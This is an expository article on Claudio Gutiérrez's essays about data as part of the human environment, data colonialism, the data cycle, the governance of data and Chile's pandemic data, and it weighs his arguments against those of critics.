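# Claudio Gutiérrez on data, artificial intelligence and society

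## Who is Claudio Gutiérrez, and what has he written about data and society?

Claudio Gutiérrez (born 1959) is a computer scientist and historian of science, and a full professor in the Department of Computer Science at the University of Chile. He studies the foundations of data: how people store data, query them and give them meaning. He has also written a few texts in Spanish, for readers outside his specialty, about how the mass collection of data affects a society. In all of them, he argues that data have become part of the environment people live in, so who controls them is as much a political question as an engineering one. He is not Claudio Gutiérrez Carranza, the Costa Rican philosopher who also wrote on artificial intelligence.

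He came to computing from mathematics and logic. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he took a degree in mathematics at the University of Chile in 1981, another in mathematical logic at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile in 1993, and a doctorate in computer science at Wesleyan University in the United States in 1999. He has worked at the University of Chile since 2000. *Claudio Gutierrez*, his profile at Chile's national research agency, ANID, lists papers on subjects ranging from equations in free groups, a topic in pure algebra, to databases and the semantic Web. The semantic Web is a plan for publishing data online in a form whose meaning programs can process. Its data consist of short statements that link one thing to another. Together these statements form a graph, which users query in a language called SPARQL. Several of his best-known papers are about what a SPARQL query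 means and how much computation it takes to answer one. The same kind of linked data underlies Tim Berners-Lee's Solid project, which would let users choose where their data are kept and which Gutiérrez twice names as a remedy in his essays.

Gutiérrez has been a senior researcher at the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data, a Chilean research centre, since 2018. In 2022 he worked on the digital platform of the Constitutional Convention, the elected body that drafted a new constitution for Chile.

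Gutiérrez's second field is history, in which he holds a master's degree from the Universidad ARCIS. He has written books on Chilean science, engineering and schooling, and an article on science under the military dictatorship, *Ciencias, golpe de Estado y dictadura en Chile* (2023). With Juan Álvarez, a colleague in his department, he reconstructed the beginnings of Chilean computing. They start with the 1930 census, for which the state used punched cards, and go on to the first digital computers, which reached the customs service in Valparaíso in 1961 and the university's engineering school a year later. In those years, demand for computing came mostly from the state, and the companies at the centre of his later essays had no counterpart.

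### The texts

In *¿Acepto las condiciones y términos del servicio?* ("Do I accept the terms and conditions of service?"), Martínez interviewed Gutiérrez about the contracts that social networks present to new users. FCFM, the university's engineering faculty, lists a feature with the same title. The interview is undated, but it must be from 2018 or later, because Martínez says the European Union's data protection regulation has been in force since May of that year. She also had in mind the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which Facebook users' data was used in political campaigns. Gutiérrez complained that users cannot negotiate these contracts. He said a fair contract would specify the data and how it would be used, and would leave users' rights over their data intact.

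Mass protests broke out in Chile on 18 October 2019 and led to a debate about a new constitution. Within weeks, officials and entrepreneurs were putting up websites to gather citizens' views. Gutiérrez responded with the first of the essays, *La tentación tecnológica* ("The Technological Temptation"), published in 2020 in issue 19 of his department's magazine, Revista Bits de Ciencia. He argued that digital technology can support democracy but cannot solve the problem of democracy and politics.

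*Gobernar el nuevo mundo de los datos* ("Governing the New World of Data") argues that data are now part of the human environment, so a society has to settle how it will make decisions about them. The pandemic prompted the paper, which opens issue 20, *Pandemia y transformación digital*, a special issue with which the editor hoped to close the year. That year is almost certainly 2020, because the issues before and after it date from 2020 and 2021.

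Gutiérrez and Andrés Abeliuk, a colleague who studies social networks and collective intelligence, wrote a short history of AI, "Historia y evolución de la inteligencia artificial", in issue 21 of Revista Bits de Ciencia, *Inteligencia artificial* (2021). They trace the field from its beginnings to networks that learn from data, and say that AI's power to transform reality enlarges the ethical dilemmas that any technology brings.

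*Colonialismo de Datos* ("Data Colonialism") followed on 17 December 2024, in an issue about computing in Latin America. In it, Gutiérrez draws on the researchers Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejías, who argue that extracting data from social life continues the colonial taking of resources. He applies their thesis to companies such as Google and Meta.

Gutiérrez also gave a talk at the Universidad de Los Lagos, in southern Chile, with slides titled *Datos como materia prima esencial en el siglo XXI* ("Data as an Essential Raw Material in the 21st Century"). He argues that data open a new stage in human life, which people have to understand before they can deal with it well. The slides are undated but probably come from between late 2018 and 2022. He signs them as a member of the Millennium Institute, which he joined in 2018, and his list of places where someone manipulated voters includes Brazil,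 probably a reference to the election of October 2018. The slides show AI translating, recognising images, summarising documents and winning at Go, but no chatbots, which would be odd after 2022.

Four of the six texts appeared in a magazine published by his own department. He was on its editorial committee in 2019, when it published *Computación y democracia*, and again in 2021 and for *Computación en Latinoamérica* (2024). According to the 2021 masthead, authors are solely responsible for their articles, and it lists an editorial committee but no outside referees. The essays are therefore signed opinion, and the standing of his research in database theory does not automatically extend to them, though this is not evidence against their arguments.

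Gutiérrez's audience also depends on the venue. In *La tentación tecnológica* he speaks to "those of us who work in digital technologies" about what they owe everyone else. In the essay on governing data, he guesses that even most of these readers will find the subject a useless digression and stop after the first paragraph, so he puts his conclusions there.

### The data cycle

Nearly everything he writes on the subject uses one scheme, the data cycle, in which data pass through four stages: generation and capture, storage, processing and analysis, and use. The names of the stages vary slightly from text to text, but their order stays the same.

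In the interview, Gutiérrez illustrated these stages to Martínez with the example of someone waiting for a bus with a phone in her pocket. The phone company captures her position, stores it with everyone else's, and uses the combined data to calculate how many people pass that corner at each hour. A bus company buys the figures so that it can add buses at busy times and withdraw them at quiet ones. More buses change when people leave home, their phones register the change, and the cycle begins again. The passenger took part in the first stage without doing anything, and had no say in the decisions that followed.

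Gutiérrez says in the talk that people have known and studied each stage of the cycle for centuries. The punched cards of the 1930 census went through all four stages. He considers the scale, the techniques of capture, and processing by machine learning to be new. The cycle helps locate responsibility. In *Gobernar el nuevo mundo de los datos*, Gutiérrez argues that responsibility for data never ends, because it begins with the definition of what to collect and returns with every use and transfer. A rule that covers only collection would not apply to the bus company's purchase.

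The new techniques of capture bring in his second distinction. Explicit data are those a person gives knowingly, such as the name and age on the phone contract. Tacit data are those a device captures without the person noticing: her position at the bus stop, the pages she reads on the way, her clicks. (In the interview he calls them "implicit".)

According to Gutiérrez in *Colonialismo de Datos*, data companies most want tacit data, because these catch people in "automatic mode", with their habits and customs, free of the bias of a considered answer. A passenger may say in a survey that she leaves home at half past seven, while her phone's location data show that she reaches the stop at eight. Gutiérrez combines this distinction with two others, one between data about nature and data about humans, and one between static data and data that show how something behaves over time. He warns that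 the resulting grid is a teaching device and that reality is subtler.

Data can be tacit even when a person has consented to their capture. In the interview, Gutiérrez came close to equating tacit data with data taken without consent when he said that contracts generally deal with explicit data and that implicit data do not appear in them. By 2024 he treated consent as a separate question. A person can consent to explicit capture by answering a survey, or to tacit capture by agreeing to be filmed while she goes about some activity. The later position is better, because the passenger may have ticked a box that allows location tracking and still not notice any of the hundreds of times it happens. Whether anyone has wronged her then depends more on the terms of that agreement, and on whether she could have refused it, than on the kind of data involved.

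### Data as a new world

In his Los Lagos talk, whose title calls data a raw material, Gutiérrez argues that this description is inadequate. He starts with size. A byte holds a character, a kilobyte a written text, a megabyte a picture or a piece of music, and a gigabyte a video. A person can still take in the contents of any of these. He places the larger units beyond that limit: the terabyte (the Library of Congress), the petabyte (a large data centre), the exabyte (all the words ever spoken) and the zettabyte (the data of the whole world). The slides give these as rough orders of magnitude. In his 2024 essay, Gutiérrez writes that the large companies work with exabytes and estimates that one exabyte would fill a million laptops.

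At that scale, he argues, data become something different in kind. He compares their place in the virtual world to that of atoms in the material one. In the essay on governing data, he writes that people used to record only a few things, in letters, photographs and statistics, and those records were static. Now there is practically a digital copy of the material world, along with the tools to transform it and experiment on it. He therefore rejects the popular comparison of data with oil, because oil acts on the environment, while data are part of the human ecosystem and give whoever holds them a direct way to act on people. He ends the talk with a stronger claim, that massive data have changed the nature of human action.

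The metaphor of atoms is apt in that everything on a screen consists of data. But it is also misleading, because atoms exist whether or not anybody looks for them, while a record exists because somebody decided to make it, in a certain format and for some purpose. Gutiérrez is aware of this difference. He complains that statistics, database research and even machine learning treat data as simply given, and his own cycle begins with an act of capture. On the change in human action, the slides list examples (addictive games, personalised advertising, the manipulation of voters, social credit in China) without figures for any of them. These examples make it plausible that data give some people new means of influencing others, but they are not enough to support the much larger claim that human action has changed its nature.

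### Training data and the history of AI

In the talk, Gutiérrez calls AI "a great application" of data. He names three ingredients: neural networks, learning algorithms and training data, the examples from which a system learns. He considers the data almost more important than the algorithms, because the algorithms are becoming standard for common applications. He says companies go after data because two firms with the same software will get different results if one has better examples.

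The history he wrote with Abeliuk explains the mechanism behind this. Early "symbolic" AI put human knowledge into a program as explicit symbols and rules. Its best-known success was Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. A neural network instead has adjustable parameters, and a method called backpropagation finds values for them that reduce the network's errors on the training data, so nobody has to write down the rules of the domain. Given enough examples, statistical inference makes up for the system's lack of expert knowledge.

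Abeliuk and Gutiérrez credit the boom of the 2010s to faster specialised hardware and a growing supply of open data, with cheap online labour to label them. Their main example is ImageNet, a free collection of 14 million images that the researcher Fei-Fei Li released in 2009. It became the basis of an annual competition, which a team from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto won in 2012 with a neural network that achieved record accuracy.

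The dependence on data has drawbacks. Training takes enormous computing resources. The authors cite an estimate that it would cost 35 million dollars to replicate the experiments behind AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go. People also have to curate the data to make them representative, or the system will reproduce their bias, as happened with language models that generated sexist and racist text. It is also harder to understand how a deep network reached a decision than to follow the reasoning of a program built on explicit rules, because the network produces no readable explanation.

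Abeliuk and Gutiérrez also note that people speak more than 7,000 languages, yet the great majority of advances in language technology apply to English. Their colleague Jorge Pérez and his students had responded to this problem by releasing a free language model for Spanish. The article's timeline ends in 2018 with BERT, a Google language model, so it doesn't cover the chatbots that came later. In 2024 Gutiérrez updated the point about data in a footnote, calling language data crucial for generative AI and citing Common Crawl as an important source of training text.

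The two authors gave a sober assessment of AI in Chile in 2021. Companies could buy AI techniques on the ordinary market and used them widely, but most start-ups applied established research, and few universities had groups that published regularly in the field. Courses and diplomas had multiplied, which the authors called a boom, with the good and bad sides of any boom.

Abeliuk and Gutiérrez close with questions in six groups: the economy, society, human beings, the environment, security and military uses, and superintelligence. They ask how people should distribute the wealth that machines create, who will decide what intelligent machines are for, who will control the biases that enter them, on purpose or otherwise, and what limit on the resources these projects consume is reasonable. They leave these questions open. They also want developers to face an ethical test like the one long required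 of biomedical research, but they do not say what it would contain. The questions may not all come from Gutiérrez. He often raises the question of who decides in his own essays, but superintelligence is not a recurring theme there, and the only work the article cites on it is a paper Abeliuk co-wrote.

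## How do data companies gain power over people?

Gutiérrez gives his fullest answer in *Colonialismo de Datos*, which begins with textbook economics. A traditional company combines land, labour and capital, to which economists soon added entrepreneurial ability, by which Gutiérrez means technology, know-how and organisation. Data companies such as Google, Meta and Tencent like to attribute their success to entrepreneurial ability, but he thinks their raw material, data, explains more. Technically, users generate these data, which raises the question of whether data should count as land, labour or capital.

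Gutiérrez doesn't choose among these answers, though he says much of the debate about data depends on the question. In his account, data for centuries belonged to nature, which economists call "land", and scientists gathered facts by observing the world. States began to process data about their populations systematically only in the twentieth century, and researchers slowly began to worry about the ethics of surveys and fieldwork. Computers and sensors later automated data collection and processing. Then the Web gave people one place to trade, work and keep up friendships, and the large data companies grew by capturing the data that passed through it.

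Who has a claim to data depends on whether they are treated as land, labour or capital. If they are land, whoever finds them may gather them. If they are labour, users have been working without pay. If they are capital, the company that paid for the servers has a claim. People who still think of data as something like rainfall records tend to see them as land, and Gutiérrez believes the companies profit from that.

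Gutiérrez classifies data in a grid, as natural or human and as explicit or tacit. Even natural data get their value from people, since a map is useful to whoever wants the territory and a weather record is useful to a farmer. Human data let a company know people and act on them directly, and they are most valuable when they are also tacit, because they then capture people unguarded. The distinction between explicit and tacit means little for natural data, since a glacier cannot notice that somebody is measuring it. The grid is therefore useful for singling out data that are both human and tacit.

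Gutiérrez calls the data in that corner the companies' real "new oil", which is odd because he had rejected the comparison in his essay on governing data. He takes the idea of data colonialism from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who also reject the comparison. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they argue that data are a social construct and that likening them to oil makes their collection look natural.

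### The four parts of a data company

Gutiérrez describes a data company as having four parts: infrastructure that captures data, infrastructure that integrates and stores them, analytics that predict what people will do, and services that apply the predictions. These parts match the stages of the data cycle.

Suppose a woman looks at tents in an online shop. She opens three product pages, goes back twice to the cheapest tent, and leaves without buying. The shop's software records the time and order of her clicks. The company stores this data with her past orders and, if it also makes her browser or phone, with data on what she did elsewhere. It then uses a statistical model to compare her with millions of other shoppers and estimate how likely she is to buy and what might persuade her. When she later opens the shop's app, the cheapest tent is at the top of the screen, with a discount that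 ends at midnight. The company gains new data about her whether or not she taps the offer.

She may be glad of the discount. But while the bus company used the passenger's data to learn about a crowd, here the result comes back to the person who supplied the data. Gutiérrez regards this return as the whole point of the business. Once the company has analysed the data, it can go back to its users with recommendations and subtle ways of steering them. He locates the power of data in this step.

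That is why Gutiérrez ranks capture and services above the other two parts. He says these two are new and create friction with the law, while storage and prediction are indispensable support. That support requires millions of servers in dozens of countries, which the companies also rent out to governments and other firms. Most of the basic software is open, including Linux, MySQL, Hadoop and Spark, so anyone may install it, but no university can run it on that scale. Gutiérrez's ranking makes sense for power over users, but it understates storage as a source of power over organisations. A ministry that rents its computing from a data company depends on that company even if the company never looks at click data.

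At first, the companies used data to improve their services. Google and Amazon used clicks to work out what people preferred, Facebook and Twitter used the ties between users to improve the service and attract more of them, and game makers studied their players to design new features. Gutiérrez calls all this "naive" and "healthy", putting both words in quotation marks. Then the companies noticed that the data were a tremendous business in themselves. Little by little, he argues, they began building services in order to capture data.

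In the case of the tents, the shop might first have used clicks to decide which products to show together. After the reversal, it might give away a hiking map to learn where hikers go. But the map would be useful to hikers whatever the shop's motive, and a company's motive is hard to establish from outside. One possible test is whether a service collects more data than it needs to work. A hiking map needs the hiker's location on the trail, but not at home. Gutiérrez doesn't apply such a test, and he offers no dates or internal documents for the change, so the reversal is best taken as a plausible account of the companies' incentives.

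### What a user agrees to

The shopper did accept the shop's terms at some point. When Martínez interviewed him about such terms, Gutiérrez said that social networks turn human relations into something material that a company can mould, direct, buy or sell. He said people accept terms they cannot negotiate because the services are so attractive. When Martínez asked whether joining a network authorises it to pass a user's data to others, Gutiérrez answered that this is exactly what is in dispute.

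Gutiérrez complained that the terms people sign leave out tacit data. If so, a signature covers only the data that matters less to the company. His complaint is too strong as a description of contracts, at least in Europe. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, requires companies to tell people that they are processing their data, for what purpose, and, if they build a profile, with what consequences.

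A better version of his argument holds even if the shop's terms mention clicks in plain words and the woman reads them. She still cannot tell what a click on a tent will reveal once the company combines it with her other purchases and with strangers' behaviour, because nobody has drawn that inference yet. Couldry and Mejias similarly argue that data without a name can identify someone as soon as a company adds a little other information, and that this makes individual consent, on which the GDPR relies, almost unworkable as a protection.

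By 2024 Gutiérrez was arguing that so few people object to data collection because companies perform a great magic trick, drawing attention away from what matters. A datum is only a mark, harmless and often useless, and taking it doesn't change the thing it came from, so a company that collects data seems to be picking up rubbish. The marks become valuable when the company combines them in the right context and processes them, and it can then use the result to affect the person they came from. Nobody minds if a botanist studies samples from a tree and returns with a product that changes how the tree grows. Doing the same to people is different, he says, because law and custom have always restricted what one person may do to another.

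The American health marketing firm Lasso illustrates how data companies gain power over people, though the example is not Gutiérrez's own. Mejias and Couldry (2024) report in *Data Grab* that Lasso uses data on diagnoses, medications, procedures and insurance to build audiences for advertisers. An advertiser can reach people with a particular medical history even if their records stay anonymous.

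### The colonial comparison

In Gutiérrez's summary, Couldry and Mejias give historical colonialism four features: it appropriated resources, formed new social orders, concentrated wealth to an extreme, and created ideologies to justify the taking. He finds all four easy to see in the digital world and does not argue for each one. *Data Grab* provides most of the missing detail. It describes how social life takes the place of land, companies rearrange daily routines so that people produce data continuously, and a few firms grow enormously rich. Talk of convenience, connection and clever machines justifies this, as talk of Christian salvation once justified colonialism. On ideology, Gutiérrez borrows a quotation from Carl Schmitt, the Nazi jurist, who held that Europeans could "take" the New World because they were intellectually superior. Gutiérrez thinks that treating data as a prize for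 technological achievement follows the same reasoning.

He also explains why the more familiar idea of a digital divide is too weak. A divide means only that some people have access to something others lack. Residents of a capital can go to big concerts and villagers cannot, but the concertgoers do not live off the villagers. Colonial companies, by contrast, lived off the people they dispossessed. His examples are sugar produced by Caribbean slaves and tin dug by Bolivian miners. Bolivia had long been independent by the time of its tin boom, however, so the tin companies exploited workers without colonial rule.

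Data companies meet this standard only in part. They could not exist without their users' data, but Gutiérrez says that colonial success also requires physical or economic coercion. He concedes that a data company's success does not depend, at least not immediately, on dispossessing its users, who sometimes seem to gain more than they lose. He puts the word "contract" in quotation marks because the user can only take it or leave it, and jokes that he paid for a free machine translation in the essay with his own data. In a 2024 interview with LSE Review of Books, Couldry and Mejias also granted that they themselves may benefit from the system, but maintained that it rests more on force than on choice, since companies often obtain consent through market pressure. That pressure must vary, since the woman can buy her tent elsewhere, but a parent whose child's school posts homework on a single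 platform has to use that platform.

Gutiérrez presents colonialism as a helpful metaphor and attributes the metaphor to Couldry and Mejias. He doesn't mention that they say they use the word "not as a metaphor" and describe data extraction as the first step in a new form of colonialism. Most critics have targeted their claim, which is harder to defend than a metaphor because a metaphor can be useful even if the comparison fails at several points. Another scholar in Chile, Tello (2023), uses the same vocabulary in *Sobre el colonialismo digital* and concludes that such criticism aims to decolonise the knowledge economy and is not a simple rejection of technology.

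### Objections and replies

The media scholars Segura and Waisbord argued in 2019 that the methods of data companies are not colonialist, because they involve no brutal physical force, and that "data extractivism" describes them better. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, reply that colonial powers also came to rely on other methods, including law and supposedly scientific data collection. They consider something colonial if it rests on a vision of the world's resources that entitles a few to take them. But if violence was just one method among several, the term "colonial" applies to far more cases and is a weaker accusation in each.

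In *From Bloody Hell to Landless Empire*, Nguyen (2024) starts from the British East India Company and suggests that data colonialism may be a counterexample to the view that colonialism requires territory and physical violence. The counterexample works only for someone who already agrees that data companies colonise, which Segura and Waisbord deny.

Irene Fubara-Manuel, in a chapter of *Dialogues in Data Power* (2024), argues that using colonisation as a loose metaphor for computing leaves the violence of colonial history unexamined. Colonial officials were capturing people's data before it was done by computer. In British-ruled Bengal, William Herschel took the handprint of a road contractor, Rajyadhar Kōnāi, in place of a signature on a deed. He then sent it to Francis Galton, who later established the science of fingerprinting. Today citizens of former colonies have to hand over more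 data than others to cross the British border. Fubara-Manuel sees these practices as one continuous history, in which data is taken without terms of service or any pretence of consent.

Couldry and Mejias deny that they hide any of this, and *Data Grab* does recount colonial killing at length. Yet it also compares terms of service with the Requerimiento of 1513, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who did not know the language. The comparison works for the incomprehensible text but not for the penalty for refusal, which was war and enslavement. Couldry and Mejias themselves say that nobody risks anything like that by declining a browser's terms.

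Clément Le Ludec, in the same chapter as Fubara-Manuel, asks who the colonised are supposed to be, and doubts that one word can cover both data workers in Madagascar and people who post pictures on Instagram. He and his colleagues interviewed 147 workers, managers and directors at ten companies in Madagascar that prepare data for AI, and surveyed 296 data workers there. The workers usually earned between 96 and 126 euros a month. Of 48 firms offering digital services in the country's tax-free zones, French entrepreneurs owned 26 and Malagasy citizens owned nine.

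Couldry and Mejias had already said that the effects are worst where data extraction overlaps with the legacy of the old colonialism. Le Ludec points to a difference in kind rather than degree, because the Malagasy workers have to live on what the data industry pays them. His objection is the most damaging for Gutiérrez, who describes the colonised as users, wherever they live, and sets aside questions of national sovereignty in a footnote. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) applies the colonial reading to people who do such work in Gutiérrez's own region, and it fits them much better than it fits the woman with the tent.

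Mejias and Couldry acknowledge a difficulty in comparing data to land. A farmer who loses her land no longer has it, but a person whose data a company copies still has whatever she had before. Economists call data a nonrival good, meaning that any number of parties can use the same data without using them up. Mejias and Couldry answer that extraction is only the first step in building a social and economic order, and that the order is what matters. They thereby concede part of the objection, because they no longer locate the wrong in the taking.

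They could have used Gutiérrez's distinction between explicit and tacit data to make a stronger argument. The objection holds for explicit data, such as a photograph the user keeps on her phone, but not for tacit data, such as her clicks, because only the company has a record of them. She can ask for that record under the GDPR, but according to *From Distorted Mirrors to Sovereign Reflections* (2026), she will usually get a static file that she can't understand and that almost no other provider will accept. In the interview, Gutiérrez wanted companies to promise that users could take their data back, with the company keeping nothing and claiming no intellectual property in them. That promise would help users little if they couldn't read the data they got back.

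In *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, a largely admiring review of *Data Grab*, Arun (2025) doubts the image of extraction because it implies that data exist in a raw form, when whoever records them has already sorted people by gender, race or something else. She compares the harm to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. The same objection applies to Gutiérrez, whose image of a datum as a mark and comparison of data with atoms both overlook that somebody chose what to record.

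Other critics find the thesis too general. Calzati (2020), in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, argues that its idea of colonialism is essentialist and overlooks historical roots. The paper also reconsiders the thesis's claims about China. Segura and Waisbord argued that weaker digital infrastructure in Latin America would keep data collection from spreading there as it had in Europe and North America. Couldry and Mejias accept that the spread is uneven, but answer that China caught up in less than half a century and that American companies are building the missing connections.

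Benedetta Brevini, also in *Dialogues in Data Power*, objects that the environment is missing. Mejias and Couldry do count environmental damage among the similarities in their 2024 book. Gutiérrez mentions energy and cooling only as physical limits on a data centre, although Chile has had disputes over data centres. In *Los centros de datos como centros de conflictos*, García (2025) studies two of these disputes, over the wetlands of Quilicura and Cerrillos in Santiago.

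### The argument without colonialism

The shop knows what discount usually persuades people like the tent shopper to buy, and she knows nothing comparable about the shop. This inequality of information follows from the four parts of a data company, and it would remain even if every user had freely agreed to the terms. Much of what worries Gutiérrez therefore does not depend on the comparison with colonies.

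The argument about concentration is also independent of the others, though the evidence for it is somewhat thinner. Couldry and Mejias describe the market as a monopsony, with a few buyers and many sellers, except that these buyers mostly get the data free. According to *Data Grab*, Facebook reaches about one in three people worldwide. Gutiérrez adds that the companies have far more computing capacity than everybody else. These figures show how big the companies are, but showing that users lack alternatives would require examining each service, which Gutiérrez doesn't do.

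Gutiérrez's case is weakest on influence over behaviour, which matters most to his argument because influence turns data into power. He cites the Cambridge Analytica affair, but it did not show how many votes anyone had changed. A data company can easily measure its own influence, for example by offering the midnight discount to half of its shoppers and comparing the two groups. Outsiders seldom see the results, so the lack of public proof is only weak evidence that the influence is small, though it gives no reason to think the influence is large.

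### Language data and generative AI

Gutiérrez remarks that language data are crucial for generative AI, which is true in the sense that a language model cannot learn without text. *Data Grab* reports that Google changed its privacy policy in July 2023 to say that it may use publicly available information to train its AI models. Google had also trained MusicLM, which generates melodies from written instructions, on 280,000 hours of music.

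But these data do not fit the rest of his scheme very well. People write posts and articles on purpose, so most of this material is explicit, while he holds that companies value tacit data most. Someone whose public web page ends up in a training set may never have accepted any terms. The company also does not need to steer her behavior afterwards. It can sell a system that does her kind of work more cheaply, as Mejias and Couldry fear, and then she has lost something even though she still has her own copy. The colonial comparison therefore fits her case better than the shopper's.

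Evidence from 2025 suggests that text alone was not enough. Arun writes that poorly paid workers in Kenya labelled data to make ChatGPT less violent, sexist and racist in the dominant languages. She thinks the model is unlikely to be proficient in the workers' own languages, but reports no test of this. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* describes companies profiting from what Latin American crowd workers know of their own cultures. Neither source measures how much a model owes to its text rather than to computing power or better algorithms, so calling the text "crucial" is safe only if the word means indispensable, not decisive. For language data, the best answer to Gutiérrez's opening question is probably labour, both of the people who wrote the text and of the low-paid workers who made it usable.

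## Who should decide what is done with data, and what has Chile decided?

A company that uses people's own data to steer them has already decided what those data are for. In *Gobernar el nuevo mundo de los datos*, Gutiérrez argues that the rest of society should have a part in that decision. He distinguishes managing data, which concerns the means of collecting, protecting and retrieving them, from governing data, which concerns ends: what the data are for, where their use is leading, and who decides both.

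Gutiérrez says the established disciplines deal only with managing data. Statisticians draw inferences from data, database researchers store them and make them quick to query, librarians arrange them by subject, and administrators keep them flowing through an organisation. None had much reason to ask what the data should be used for, because a survey or a laboratory record supported a decision somebody was already making. He thinks this changed once companies and governments began to use data to direct what people do.

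Means and ends are hard to separate in practice. An engineer who sets a hospital's system to delete names after a year makes a technical choice that also rules out any study following patients for ten years. So it's better to ask both of Gutiérrez's questions about every choice than to leave the means to engineers and the ends to politicians.

The distinction adds to his case against comparing data with oil. He likens the race for data to the conquest of the Americas, the Californian gold rush and the oil of the Middle East. The riches are supposedly just lying there, whoever exploits them first wins, and everyone else serves as raw material. The comparison prompts useful questions about whether the resource is infinite, who owns and regulates it, and whether its use does harm. But people ask these questions about things they might exhaust, like fish and forests, or things that might poison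 them, like plastics.

He considers the direct effect of data on people orders of magnitude more complex, and says it reaches beyond culture, institutions and habits to human instincts and biology. He gives no evidence for the last two, but his argument doesn't need them. A regulator can cap oil production and fine a company for a spill, but caps and fines would not settle whether a games company may use what it knows about a teenager to keep her playing.

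### Five levels of governance

Gutiérrez names five levels at which someone has to decide about data. A single positive COVID-19 test involves decisions at all five, though the example is not his.

At the personal level, the patient decides where to keep the result and whom to tell. Gutiérrez asks what data a person produces and receives, how much exposure she wants, and what ownership she has. People took ownership for granted when they kept their papers at home, but it became a question again once their data was stored on somebody else's servers.

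The next level is public space, which he says the Web began to create for data. Here the patient's result becomes one case on a map of infections, shared as her "contribution" to statistics. The questions at this level are about living together: how to protect vulnerable people, reconcile surveillance against crime with freedom, and regulate political messages.

In an organisation such as her clinic, managers have to decide who is responsible for the accuracy of the record and who may open it. At the national level, Gutiérrez follows the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank that wants governments to balance the economic gains from data against privacy, public safety, an open and democratic society, and national sovereignty. A health ministry that wants to use the patient's record for research has to strike that balance.

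Gutiérrez says the most important issues are international, because data cross borders easily, which benefits transnational companies and makes things difficult for states. But he gives these issues only one paragraph and raises no question of his own in it. An obvious question is which country's law applies when the patient and the clinic are in Chile and the server is in Virginia.

Gutiérrez deliberately leaves the answers open, since he only wants to interest readers in problems that a community has to resolve together. He does say in the essay's last sentence that each country, each community and each person should decide "sovereignly". But he does not say whose claim should come first when they conflict, for example if a patient wants her test result deleted, her neighbours want it on the map and the ministry wants it for its forecasts.

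### The COVID-19 data

Gutiérrez's one extended example is Chile's handling of pandemic data, which he calls a textbook case of the complete absence of policy. He accuses the ministers of Health and of Science of guarding the data like a treasure, as people in the nineteenth century guarded experimental reports. He says nobody had made clear what the data were for, who could have access to them, or how to enrich them and collect them better. He saw no effort to anonymise them, and great confusion about whose data they were and what rights those people had. Without a policy, he writes, officials locked the data away from every use except their own. He adds in a parenthesis that there was "manipulation and deceit", made easier because nobody else could see the data.

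He cites no source for any of this and names no falsified figure to support the charge of deceit. The claim that nobody else had access is too broad, because from 2020 the Science Ministry published pandemic figures in a public online repository. But these were mostly totals, and a researcher who wants to know which patients recover fastest needs individual records.

Officials also had good reason to withhold individual records, because in a small town an age and a diagnosis may be enough to identify a patient. Gutiérrez partly concedes this when he complains about anonymisation, since officials could not responsibly have released records that nobody had anonymised. His criticism is stronger if it means that the ministries should have decided beforehand who could use the records and for what, and made them safe to share.

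### Personal control and common ownership

Gutiérrez proposes the idea of a commons for data in public space. In his Los Lagos talk, he leads up to it with the economists' definition of a public good as something that is nonrival, as data are, and that is difficult or impossible to stop anyone from enjoying. Street lighting is a standard example. Data don't meet the second condition when a company keeps them on its own servers, so most of the data he worries about are not public goods now and would become so only if somebody opened them to everyone.

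A commons is a resource, such as a fishing ground, that a community shares and looks after under its own rules, which can restrict who has access. Gutiérrez quotes Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom, who applied the idea to knowledge in a 2006 book. They hold that any analysis of a commons is essentially about equity (whether people take and contribute fairly), efficiency (whether they use the resource well) and sustainability (what becomes of it in the long run). Gutiérrez wants such rules to cover the whole data cycle. Data don't run out as fish can, so a community that shares them has less to fear from overuse than from false entries, the exposure of its members, or an outsider who copies everything and sells it back.

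His other main remedy, Solid, gives control to the individual. Gutiérrez describes it as a set of conventions and tools for building decentralised applications out of linked data. At present, a company that offers an online address book usually stores the addresses too. With Solid, the user keeps them in a personal store, called a pod, with a provider of her choice. An application asks permission to read or change a particular part of the pod. She can grant permission and later withdraw it, though Solid can't make the application delete what it has already copied. She can also open the same address book to a rival application, which can read it at once because both follow the same conventions. She wouldn't need the static file that people usually get when they ask for their data under the GDPR.

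In 2024 Gutiérrez conceded that Solid and similar projects were largely unknown to the general public. Companies that profit from clicks are probably a bigger obstacle, because they have little to gain from software that leaves the click data with users. Gutiérrez remarks that colonial power also served to stop other models from developing.

The address book also shows that his two remedies can conflict. It belongs to her, but everything in it is about other people, who never agreed to let the application read their numbers. A genetic test likewise reveals something about her brothers and sisters. Solid lets her alone decide what happens to such data. If a community owned the data instead, its majority could vote to publish what she wants to keep private. Gutiérrez recommends Solid and the common good within a page of each other and does not discuss the conflict.

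One item in his 2024 list, differential privacy, goes some way towards resolving it. The idea is to add a little random noise to statistics before publishing them. Take any two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's record. A publishing procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, any given set of published figures is almost as likely with her test result in the data as without it. The community therefore gets its map of infections, and the map reveals very little that depends on her having taken part.

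But if the map shows that most people in her district are infected, her employer can draw a conclusion about her even if she never took a test. She could not have prevented that by withholding permission to use her own data. This is the best reason to let a community decide about aggregate figures while each person decides about her own record. Gutiérrez's levels suggest this division, but it would not settle what to do about the address book.

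### The remedies of the 2024 essay

Gutiérrez thinks the most important contribution computer scientists can make is to build applications that let people, organisations and communities control their own data. His examples include a single electronic health record, distributed infrastructure for public administration and, for AI, open language models. He also mentions public repositories whose data follow shared quality standards, so that they serve everyone, not only those with special powers.

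Gutiérrez doesn't define "open model". If he means one that anyone may download and run, a ministry could use it on its own machines without sending citizens' letters to a data company. The people whose writing trained the model would have no more say in it than in a closed one, so this remedy helps those who use AI more than those who supplied the data.

He ends with six suggestions, some of them borrowed from a "decalogue" that Paola Ricaurte published in 2023 in a collection on resisting data colonialism:

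1. Notice how the collection of data works in your daily life.
2. Treat data as a common good, and teach your communities about their possibilities and dangers.
3. Support laws and policies against the abuses of platforms, the concentration of markets and the deepening of digital divides.
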